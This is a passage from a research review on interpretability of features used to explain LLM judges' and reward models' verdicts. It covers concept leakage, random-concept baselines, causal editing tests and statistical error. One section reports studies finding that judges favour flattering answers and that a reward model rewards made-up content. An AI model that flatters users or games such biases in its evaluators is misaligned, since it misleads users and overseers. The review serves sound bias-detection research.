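Supervised extraction tends to produce features of this kind, as we can see from the training signal. Let $h$ be the layer from which a method takes its features, $s=w\cdot h$ the output, $p$ the predicted probability of a positive verdict and $y$ the actual verdict (1 or 0). With the usual logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the layer is

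$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h}=(p-y)\,w .$$

Whatever the text is about, training on its label pushes $h$ forwards or backwards along the single direction $w$. Training encourages the network to detect refusal, length or concrete steps only insofar as this moves $h$ the right way along $w$, and it doesn't require the network to represent the three separately.

Suppose a text's position along $w$ is the sum of −2 if it refuses, 1 if it gives concrete steps, and half its length on some scale. An answer that refuses, lists steps and has a length of 2 is at 0, and so is an empty reply, which has none of these properties. A language model prompted to describe this direction from examples will be given texts that the judge rates alike but that may have little else in common.

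This is a plausible explanation for the shortage of readable features among supervised methods, but Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test it. A simple test would be to predict the verdicts from the first component of supervised PCA alone. If the resulting AUC were close to the full AUC, the network would have encoded most of its information about the verdicts in one direction.

The packing should be less severe when there are many possible decisions. A classifier with $C$ classes can use up to $C-1$ independent directions, which is 199 for 200 bird species but one for a choice between two answers. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trained SAEs on networks that classify images of birds, skin lesions and everyday objects. They had GPT-4.1 name the features and label images for each named concept, then trained a new layer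 to predict those labels. On the birds, the layer's average AUC was 0.90. These networks evidently still had plenty of nameable structure after training on decisions, so the results for two-way decisions may not carry over to classifiers with many classes.

### Activations that carry more than their names

A feature can also predict well because its activations contain information that its description doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers with a narrow layer of named concepts.

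Koh and colleagues' original study, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), found no trade-off on knee X-rays and bird photographs, where the models predicted the concepts accurately and did about as well on the task as ordinary networks. But even accurate concept predictions can leak information beyond the concepts, because a model usually passes on a "soft" prediction such as 0.3 instead of a "hard" yes or no, and the exact number can carry extra information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reported that soft predictions contained much more than the concepts, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task and the concept model had learned them before seeing the task. With handwritten digits, the activations for the concept "4" roughly preserved the first principal component of the images. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022)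 explains that the concept scores are a projection of the data, which keeps some of the data's structure whatever the concepts are called.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft predictions $\hat c$ give about the label $y$ beyond what the hard concepts $c$ give:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

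where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Consider answers that don't refuse, half of them friendly and half curt. A refusal detector gives the friendly ones 0.05 and the curt ones 0.30, and both count as "no". If the judge rejects 20% of the friendly answers and 80% of the curt ones, it rejects half overall, so the hard concept leaves one full bit of uncertainty. Knowing the soft score reduces this to 0.72 bits, which makes the leakage 0.28 bits. A classifier can use the gap between 0.05 and 0.30 to predict rejections, and its explanation will credit refusal for what curtness did.

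Here the refusal score leaks information about the verdict. It could also leak information about another named concept, such as length, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) counts this as a separate kind of leakage. Hard concepts prevent both kinds if the model learns them independently of the task, but they also discard the model's uncertainty about borderline cases.

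*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes hybrid models, which add unnamed features to the named ones and so give the classifier a more direct way to predict without relying on the named features. A regression fitted to every extracted feature can likewise rely on features that have no description.

Errors in the concept labels can have a similar effect. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study models that learn concepts from labels supplied by another model. They find that the size of the labelling error matters less than its pattern. If the labelling model misses refusals at random, the mistakes can cancel out, but if it marks every curt answer as a refusal, the feature labelled "refusal" tracks curtness instead. A concept learned from one dataset can also change meaning when applied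 to another. To detect this risk, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The more easily it succeeds, the less they trust the transferred concept.

### Predicting from meaningless concepts

The most striking evidence that prediction doesn't require meaning comes from replacing the concepts with random ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues show why this can work perfectly. Suppose the embeddings have $d$ coordinates but all lie in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, so that each is $z=Uq$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and some $k$ numbers $q$. Take $K\ge k$ random directions as the rows of a matrix $P$, so that the meaningless activations are $c=Pz$. Then

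$$z=U(PU)^{\dagger}c ,$$

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by $PU$. A linear classifier can include this step in its weights and reproduce the original predictions exactly. In the three-concept example from earlier, where embeddings had two coordinates, any two random directions would do unless they happened to be parallel. This extends the mixing argument, since the random features are an invertible mixture of the coordinates that vary.

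Real embeddings only roughly fit this description, but experimental results are consistent with it. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which classifiers stayed accurate with random concepts once there were nearly as many concepts as embedding coordinates. Its example is a model that classifies pictures of cats using the concepts "body paint" and "doors". De Santis and colleagues put the threshold for this problem lower, at around half as many concepts as coordinates. The judge studies use 32 features, far fewer than half of the 1,536 coordinates, so the problem should be smaller there, although text embeddings may vary in far fewer than 1,536 dimensions.

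De Santis and colleagues measured how the effect depends on the number of concepts behind each decision. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is how many concepts it takes to reach 95% of the total absolute contribution, averaged over images and classes. For example, if the contributions for one image and class are 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first three make up 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3.

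De Santis and colleagues then replaced the concepts for the 200 bird species with random words. One existing method, VLG-CBM, was almost as accurate as the unrestricted network at an NCC of only 1.5, with random words as well as with real concepts. This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes, so learning a concept is nearly the same as learning the class. When the researchers looked for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both kinds of concept, and real concepts were slightly more accurate at a low NCC. In the researchers' own method, real concepts were clearly more accurate than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but this advantage disappeared at an NCC of about 10 or more.

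We would expect this from the mixing argument. Meaningful axes help when a decision may use only a few of them, but a classifier that can combine many features can make up for bad axes. Accuracy without a limit on the number of features is therefore a poor measure of concept quality. Even at a low NCC, random words did much better than guessing, so a limit reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

Scores meant to measure meaning can have the same weakness. Benson and colleagues compared features of satellite-image embeddings with 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland. A raw coordinate typically aligned with 12 groups, while 88% of SAE features aligned with at most one. But an SAE with random, fixed decoder directions showed the same pattern, so the pattern must come from sparsity rather than from learning good directions. Most of the trained SAE's features aligned with no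 group, which makes them specific but not necessarily readable.

### Do better-fitting models have less readable features?

None of these mechanisms forces readability to fall as prediction improves. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) ran an early test of whether it falls in practice. They studied topic models, which represent each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. They fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and measured how well each model predicted the words of unseen documents.

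Eight paid online workers then did each of two kinds of intruder test. In one, they saw a topic's five most probable words and a word from another topic, and had to find the odd one out. In the other, they saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and had to pick the topic that was irrelevant to the document according to the model.

The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, usually predicted unseen words best with 100 or 150 topics, but it generally did worst in both tests with people. Across the models, better prediction did not bring better agreement with people, and agreement often fell as prediction improved. Chang and colleagues suggest that finer topics are less useful to people.

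The result shows that fit can't be used to measure readability, but it is weaker evidence that improving one worsens the other. The differences in fit were small. With 150 topics, the correlated model gave unseen Wikipedia words a probability about 4% higher on average than the next-best model did. For the newspaper articles, one of the other models did about 0.9% better than the correlated model. The word test may also have understated how readable the correlated model's topics were. As Chang and colleagues point out, the intruding word could come from a closely related topic, which makes it hard to spot even when the topic is coherent. Also, predicting a document's words is more like reconstructing an embedding than predicting a decision.

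*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested 90 SAEs on a different use, steering. Researchers steer a language model by adding a feature's direction to its internal representation as it writes, to try to make the text show the concept. The SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Another language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one made the score zero.

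The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between readability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Kendall's tau is the share of SAE pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. There was no clear correlation at 160 or more.

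The researchers also selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, which roughly doubled the steering scores. They report that the correlation vanishes among these features, but their figure of −0.069 compares readability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score afterwards. If selection raised a readable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.36 (an 80% gain) and a less readable one's from 0.10 to 0.20 (a 100% gain), the readable SAE would still steer better. The result shows that readability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but leaves open whether it predicts how well the selected features steer.

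Steering also differs from prediction because a predictor reads a feature's activation, whereas steering pushes along the feature's direction and depends on how the rest of the network responds. A refusal feature might track refusals perfectly and still fail to produce them when steered. The 0.298 is therefore evidence that readability and usefulness are only loosely related, but it doesn't measure how closely readability is related to AUC.

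### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, such as detecting a given concept, steering towards it or making a model forget it. They expect SAEs to do better at discovering concepts that nobody could have specified beforehand, such as what makes people click on a headline.

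*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, classifiers using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not outperform classifiers using the language model's own representations, even when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one answer was rare. Their explanation is that SAE features are computed from the representations, so they can't contain more information. The same reasoning explains why the whole embedding predicted people's choices better than 32 SAE features did in Movva and colleagues' study.

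*SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes it unlikely that noisy labels have hidden an advantage of SAEs. It uses artificial representations built from known features, so the labels are exact. Linear classifiers trained on these labels detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88.

An F1 of 0.88 is poor for someone who has labels, but quite good for a method that never saw any, and discovery needs only enough accuracy to suggest the right concept. De Santis and colleagues' method relies on this division of labour, since it uses an SAE to find concepts and a separately trained layer to detect them. Its results therefore bear on the second half of the claim:

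| Source of the concepts | Accuracy on birds, NCC of 5 | Accuracy on birds, average over NCC 5–30 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the network (De Santis and colleagues) | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Language model, every concept checked in every image (VLG-CBM variant) | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Language model, matched through image–text similarity (LF-CBM) | 58.1% | 71.1% |
| Unrestricted network, for reference | 76.7% | 76.7% |

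At an NCC of 5, concepts discovered by the SAE predicted the species better than concepts proposed in advance by language models. The lead may not be due to discovery alone, because the labels also differed. GPT-4.1 labelled images for the SAE's concepts, while the VLG-CBM variant used labels from an object detector, and its concept layer predicted those labels with an average AUC of only 0.62. Having GPT-4.1 label both sets of concepts would show how much of the lead comes from discovery.

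So Peng and colleagues are right that poor results on known concepts don't count against SAEs as tools for discovery. It is less certain that SAEs are the best tool for discovery, especially since ExperiGen's language model agents found more valid hypotheses than an SAE in the comparison described earlier. Peng and colleagues also mention encouraging recent results on known concepts, so the division between discovering concepts and working with known ones isn't absolute.

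### Drawing the frontier

A comparison that tests each method at one setting can't show whether a method is better or has merely traded readability for prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest optimising along the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither score can improve without the other getting worse. Researchers could draw it in the following way:

1. **Vary the settings.** Run each method with different numbers of features, say 16, 32, 64 and 128. For SAEs, also vary how many are active per input. To vary supervision, train on the reconstruction error plus $\gamma$ times the error in predicting the verdicts. With $\gamma=0$ the method ignores the verdicts, and raising $\gamma$ gives them more influence.
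2. **Describe and check.** Do this for every feature in the usual way, and keep those that pass a fixed threshold.
3. **Predict from the described features only.** Refit the classifier on the features that passed. A stricter version discards their activations and has a language model label each input from the descriptions, which stops unnamed information from leaking into the prediction.
4. **Mark the dominated settings.** One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The settings that no other dominates form the frontier.

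The numbers in this table are invented. Fidelity is the average correlation between the descriptions and the activations of the features that passed.

| Setting | Features that passed | Fidelity | AUC, all features | AUC, described features | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 32 features, 2 active | 20 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | frontier |
| SAE, 32 features, 4 active | 18 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.62 | frontier |
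| SAE, 32 features, 4 active, weak supervision | 14 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.69 | frontier |
| SAE, 128 features, 4 active | 62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.65 | dominated |
| SAE, 32 features, 4 active, strong supervision | 4 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.64 | dominated |
| PCA, 32 features | 5 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.55 | dominated |

Strong supervision gives by far the best AUC when the classifier uses every feature, which would put it on the frontier if predictive power were measured that way. But most of its predictive power comes from features nobody can describe, and weak supervision beats it on both fidelity and the AUC of the described features. Testing only no supervision and strong supervision would have made interpretability and predictive power seem to conflict more than they do.

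Neither score measures how much there is to read. In the invented table, the SAE with 128 features is dominated, but an auditor might still prefer its 62 descriptions to 14. Someone who wants short explanations would prefer fewer descriptions and could compare methods at the same NCC, as De Santis and colleagues do.

*AnyBottle* (2026), which introduces a bottleneck model for images, plots accuracy against the number of concepts. On three of its datasets, the model needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of the accuracy it had with the full set. The curve shows where extra concepts stop improving prediction, but it doesn't separate concepts whose names fit from those whose names don't. Repeating the plot with only the concepts that pass a description check would show how accurate the model is when it uses concepts a reader can understand.

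## Whether a predictive concept causes the decision

Suppose a judge prefers long answers and ignores formality. It picks 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones, whatever their tone. Formal answers tend to be long, so 1,000 answers might divide like this:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 answers, 70% win | 100 answers, 70% win |
| Short | 100 answers, 30% win | 400 answers, 30% win |
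| All | 500 answers, 62% win | 500 answers, 38% win |

Formal answers win 24 percentage points more often than informal ones, so a formality feature helps predict the verdicts. But rewriting an answer in a formal tone without changing its length wouldn't affect its chance of winning. Length confounds the comparison because formal answers tend to be longer and length influences the verdict.

Comparing answers of similar length reveals the problem, because formality makes no difference to the verdicts among them. Researchers can make this comparison only for properties they have thought to measure, and only if the data include some short formal answers and some long informal ones. If every formal answer were long and every informal one short, no analysis of the verdicts could show whether the judge responded to formality or length. Features from a separate encoder describe the text, so even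 if they predicted every verdict, researchers would still not know which property the judge responded to.

### The length-controlled win rate

To reduce this problem, Wedgwood and colleagues use a measure from Movva and colleagues that holds length constant. They calculate it separately for each feature:

1. Keep only the pairs of answers on which the feature is active.
2. For each pair $i$, set $D_i=1$ if the activation is positive and $D_i=0$ if it is negative. Let $x_i$ be the difference in word count between the answers, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
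3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from these two numbers, $\Pr(y_i=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta D_i+\gamma x_i)$, where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability.
4. For each pair, predict the probability with a positive sign and with a negative one, leaving the length difference as it is. The average change over the $n$ pairs is the result:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_i\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta+\gamma x_i)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma x_i)\big].$$

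Suppose the regression gives $\alpha=-0.4$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$. If both answers are equally long, flipping the sign raises the probability from 40% to 60%. If one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the increase is slightly smaller, 18.6 percentage points. To get a margin of error, Wedgwood and colleagues repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the pairs and report the range containing the middle 90% of results.

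Their main text describes this regression as "holding other features constant", but the formula in their appendix includes only one feature and the length difference. This matters when features overlap. If refusals are usually curt and the judge dislikes only curtness, the refusal feature will also get a negative win rate, unless the length difference fully captures curtness. Adding the other 31 activations to the regression would match the main text's description and show which features still predict the judge's decisions when the others are held constant.

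The control for length is also imperfect. It assumes that each extra word shifts the log-odds by the same amount, which would be wrong for a judge that favors added detail up to a point and then penalizes it. Some of the effect of length would then remain and could be mistaken for an effect of formality. It is also unclear what a length-controlled preference measures for features that track wordiness itself, like many of those from the academic questions.

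Controlling for length can also remove part of the effect of a concept. Concrete steps make an answer longer, and a judge might favor them partly for the detail they add. The length-controlled win rate excludes any effect that works through length. It therefore suits an auditor who wants to know whether steps matter apart from length, but not someone deciding whether to add steps to an answer.

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features cause people's choices. They add that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't causal. A reward model trained on the choices in the table above might well learn to reward formality, even though formality didn't influence those choices.

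### Selecting features within groups

Researchers can also account for known confounders when they select features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* gives the example of national parks. Talking about them predicts an American politician's party, but only because public land is unevenly distributed across states. The study therefore looks for features that predict the outcome within researcher-defined groups, such as speeches on the same policy area.

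The main method subtracts the group's average from each activation and each outcome before running the lasso. In the table above, long answers have an average win rate of 70% and short answers 30%, whether they are formal or informal. Formality therefore has no association with winning within either group, so the lasso should drop it. The method also gives more weight to texts from rare groups, because the lasso might otherwise miss a difference that exists only in those groups.

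Subtracting averages doesn't help if a feature's effect reverses between groups. A judge might reward refusals of dangerous requests and penalize refusals of harmless ones, so the two effects cancel overall. A second method handles this by adding the product of each feature and each grouping variable to the lasso, which lets a feature have a different weight in each group.

The study tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that the correct hypotheses were known. When the relevant topics were rarest, the averaging method, which subtracts averages and reweights, had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary lasso and 0.68 for a language model that saw examples of the correct contrast. The product method did no better than the ordinary lasso in this case. When the effect reversed between periods, the product method had an F1 of 0.58, the ordinary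 lasso 0.36 and the averaging method 0.34. To choose between the two methods, a researcher therefore needs some idea of which problem to expect.

On real speeches and classroom transcripts, experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses that only one of the two methods had produced. Those from the averaging method scored 3.1 out of 5 on average and those from the ordinary lasso 2.5, but each average covers only about five hypotheses. According to the study, its methods can't correct for variables the researcher omits or turn the hypotheses into causal claims. They also need categories, so a researcher would have to divide answer length into bands, and longer answers might still win more often within each band.

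### Editing the text and asking again

A more direct test, which also works for closed models, is to change only the named property in a text and ask the model again. In the formality example, a researcher would rewrite informal answers in a formal tone at the same length, and the judge's choices should stay the same.

Language models usually do the rewriting, and they tend to change more than they were asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* by adding typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, a property that shouldn't matter to a reward model. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

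The researchers therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and its reward was also −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the experiment, this double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

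Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to that of the property under study. The first assumption is doubtful for formality. Suppose formal rewrites average 150 words and informal ones 100, and a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and ignores tone. Comparing the two rewrites would suggest that formality adds 0.5 points, although the whole difference is due to length. Rewriting twice cancels changes that happen in both directions, such as corrected typos, but not changes that reverse with the property, such as this difference in length. Researchers should therefore measure length and other likely side changes in both versions, and discard pairs that differ too much.

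For some concepts, it is unclear what an edit should look like. Meissen and colleagues generated pairs of images that differed in one feature and used them to help a language model describe that feature. On faces, where a feature might be a hat or glasses, the descriptions had an F1 of 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when the contrasting images were chosen at random. The generated pairs did worse than random images on satellite images (65.2% versus 69.6%) and tissue slides (60.5% versus 68.4%). Removing a person's glasses leaves the same face, but there is no obvious version of a picture of open water without the water. Similarly, an editor can delete emojis from a written answer, but can't easily turn an answer about concrete structures into one that embraces uncertainty without rewriting most of it.

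Researchers also differ on whether editing one property should leave everything else fixed. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), an ideal edit changes one property and whatever that property affects. If formality requires more words, an ideal edit that makes a text more formal would also make it longer. Such edits are impossible to produce exactly, so the study uses language models to approximate them.

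*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by using generated texts. The researchers specify how concepts such as an applicant's education and experience influence one another, and a language model writes a CV from the resulting values. To change one concept, they give it a new value, update the concepts that depend on it, keep all the random inputs fixed and have the language model write the text again. If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the new one and $f$ the model under study, the effect on this case is $f(x')-f(x)$. The overall effect is the average over cases.

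Toker and colleagues used these effects to score methods that estimate how much each concept matters. One of their scores checks only whether a method ranks the concepts correctly. For example, if changing an applicant's experience shifts the probability of a good rating by 0.20 and changing their age shifts it by 0.02, a method that scores these changes as 5 and 1 ranks them correctly. The best methods matched each text with similar texts that had a different value of the concept, but even they left much room for improvement. The same test could check whether the concept features with the highest win rates also influence a judge most, at least on synthetic texts.

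### What text edits show about judges and reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the double-rewrite method to four reward models and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each of five properties, they made pairs of answers to 100 questions, in which one version had more of the property. Three people also chose between the versions in each pair, and the majority choice counted.

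The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. These preferences are not necessarily biases, because people may share them. The reward models disagreed with people on about 15% of the pairs about lists, but on more than half of those about jargon and vagueness. The judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across all five properties, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

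The examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues print suggest that their edits changed more than the intended concept. The edit that adds jargon to a nine-word sentence about exercise also lengthens it to 15 words. The wordy version of another sentence adds the claims that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol. Some of the preference for wordy answers may therefore be a preference for detail.

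These results also help settle how much length matters. Reber and colleagues had concluded that reward models' apparent preference for long answers might come mainly from comparing long and short answers without accounting for their other differences. Bharadwaj and colleagues' 60.1% suggests a real but modest preference. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and also found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persist.

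The cleanest edits leave the answer untouched. Xu and colleagues did this for four of their seven biases by adding labels and notes. For the two kinds of edit that rewrote the prose, they asked people to confirm that quality had stayed the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also distinguishes rewriting an answer from changing its surroundings, such as by putting the worse answer first or adding a note that most people preferred it. But edits to the surroundings change only properties outside the answer, whereas concept features from the answers' embeddings describe the answer itself.

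The studies above mostly edited properties that researchers already suspected, whereas *RewardExplainer* uses edits to test explanations that a language model proposes for individual pairs of answers. If the explanation is that concrete examples raise an answer's score, adding examples to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Both edits had the predicted effect for only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations, depending on the reward model, even though the explanations were 75% to 79% accurate by the study's measure of how well they predict the preferred answer.

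Failing the test doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the rewriter may have made the edit badly, or the score may already have been as high as examples could make it. Training explainers on the results of such edits, so that they preferred explanations that had passed both tests, helped somewhat. They reached 38% to 48% on the same three reward models.

This kind of test would suit the 18 readable features that Wedgwood and colleagues found. An auditor could edit answers to match each description and repeat the judge's comparison. Searching for unsuspected biases can also turn up specific candidates for editing. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases, and found that one leading reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Redundant spacing is especially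 easy to add or remove.

### Changing a feature inside the model

When the features come from the model's own internal representation, researchers can change a feature by ablating it or adding more of its direction. If the output changes, the direction can influence the decision, regardless of what it correlates with in the data. This is stronger evidence of causation than predictive power, but it requires controls because a large enough change to a representation will disrupt almost any model.

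Xu and colleagues limited how strongly they pushed along each bias direction. At least 93% of the judge's outputs had to remain valid scores, and the judge had to preserve the order of the answers at least as well as it did after a comparable edit to the text. Besides comparing the directions with random ones, they swapped directions between types of bias to check that a direction didn't simply shift every score. They claim only that these directions are sufficient to produce biased scores. The judge might normally produce the same biased scores through a different mechanism, and testing that would require tracing the effect through the network.

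Changing a feature doesn't test whether its description is accurate. Suppose a feature's direction is 0.8 parts refusal and 0.6 parts curtness, and a language model describes it as "refuses the request" because most of the strongest examples are refusals. The judge's score doesn't depend on refusal but falls by 3 for each unit of curtness. If the activation is 2, ablating the feature removes 1.2 units of curtness and raises the score by 3.6. A reader who trusts the description would conclude that refusals lower the score, although the whole increase came from removing curtness. The flip rates of ClassifSAE and competing methods are therefore evidence that the directions affect decisions, but not that the concepts in their descriptions do.

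Xu and colleagues' directions are less exposed to this problem, because they come from pairs of inputs that differ in a known way. For features that get their descriptions afterwards, a researcher could combine the two kinds of intervention:

1. Edit the text so that only the described property changes, and check that the feature's activation changes with it.
2. Check that the decision changes too.
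3. Run the model on the edited text again, but hold the feature at its original activation. If the decision returns to what it was, the effect of the edit passes through the feature.

In the curtness example, turning a curt refusal into an equally curt but helpful answer would lower the activation but leave the score unchanged, so the description would fail at the second step. If the decision changed and stayed changed at the third step, the description would name something that affects the judge's decision, but not through this feature. Duplicate features could also produce this result. With a separate encoder, only the first two steps are possible.

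This kind of intervention may also have no effect on a bias. Fein and colleagues divide reward model failures into those that a linear intervention can fix and those that it can't. They reduced simple biases from spurious correlations without lowering the quality of the rewards. If intervening on one direction fails, the concept may still influence the decision, because the model may represent it in a more complicated way.

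### Benchmarks for locating causal variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares extraction methods by intervention. One of its two parts tests how well methods locate a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the model is thought to compute on the way to its output. A method turns an internal representation into features and picks those that should carry the variable. The evaluators then change these features and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

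Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and the variable being tested is the 1 carried from the units to the tens. Replacing the features for the carry with their values from 12 + 25, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Replacing a feature that only correlates with the carry would leave the answer at 42, even if that feature predicts the carry well.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that looks for directions where such replacements have the intended effect, did best. SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the representation, which they are supposed to improve on. This doesn't count against SAEs as tools for discovery, because the variable is a known concept and DAS trains on interventions like those in the test. The benchmark also doesn't contradict the SAEs' lead in readability, since it never uses descriptions.

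*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved substantially on these results by using nonlinear functions or small neural networks in training. These gains are harder to interpret than those of a linear method. A flexible network trained to make interventions succeed might construct the variable from other information in the representation, even if the model never computes it as a separate quantity. Testing the same method on a model with random weights would help show how much of its success comes from the method itself.

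## Random baselines, repeated runs and margins of error

Repeating a comparison of extraction methods would give slightly different scores, because the test inputs, training runs and language models' replies would all vary. We can trust a ranking only where the gaps between methods are larger than this variation.

### Sampling error in the judge study

Wedgwood and colleagues test each logistic regression on 20% of their 27,734 pairs, which is about 5,547. For an AUC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ pairs with one verdict and $n_0$ with the other, a common approximation for the standard error is

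$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1n_0}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_0=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

The two $Q$ terms are needed because an AUC uses each case in many comparisons. $Q_1$ estimates how often two positive cases both score above the same negative one, and $Q_0$ estimates how often one positive case scores above two negative ones.

GPT-5.1 chose the second answer on 53% of pairs, so we can treat the verdicts as evenly split, with about 2,773 of each. The standard error is then 0.0074 for an AUC of 0.63 and 0.0058 for an AUC of 0.81. If two methods near 0.63 were tested on separate pairs, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt2\times0.0074\approx0.010$, and the 95% margin would be about ±0.02. Differential PCA leads the differential SAE by 0.02 for GPT-5.1 and by 0.01 for the other two judges, so its lead could be noise. The supervised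 methods' lead of 0.18 is about 19 standard errors, which is too large to be noise.

However, the methods share the same test pairs, or could easily do so, and this calls for a paired test. A pair with an unusual verdict lowers every method's AUC, so much of the error cancels when we subtract one AUC from another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

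With $\rho=0.8$ the standard error falls to 0.0047. A gap of 0.02 would be more than four standard errors and a gap of 0.01 about two, so PCA's small lead may be real. To find out, Wedgwood and colleagues could resample the test pairs 1,000 times, as they already do for win rates, and compute the difference between the AUCs each time. PCA's lead with all three judges adds little evidence, because the judges read the same pairs and mostly agreed.

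### Why one count says little about the next

The differential SAE's 18 readable features and PCA's four each come from a single run, so we can't estimate how much these counts would vary between runs. The permutation test doesn't measure this variation, because the features are held fixed during the test.

Two sources of variation are missing. An SAE starts from random weights, so another run may learn different features. PCA has no random start and returns the same components from the same data. The results of checking the descriptions also vary. On 100 pairs, a description needs roughly 66 correct replies to pass. If its true accuracy is 66%, the standard error is about five percentage points, and it will pass about half the time. With ten such borderline features, the count would vary by one or two between repeats, even with the same features and descriptions.

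A gap of 14 would be unremarkable only if the SAE's count had a standard deviation of about 7 between runs. That seems unlikely, since Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of seven datasets and averaged 19.6 readable features. The ranking of the differential SAE and its lasso version is much less certain. The lasso chose from the same 128 features for three judges who agreed on about 82% of pairs, yet the number of readable features it chose ranged from 7 to 17. The top of that range is only one short of 18.

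### Different seeds, different features

A random seed is the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. An early paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust across two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a different conclusion with larger SAEs and a newer design. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, the two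 SAEs shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

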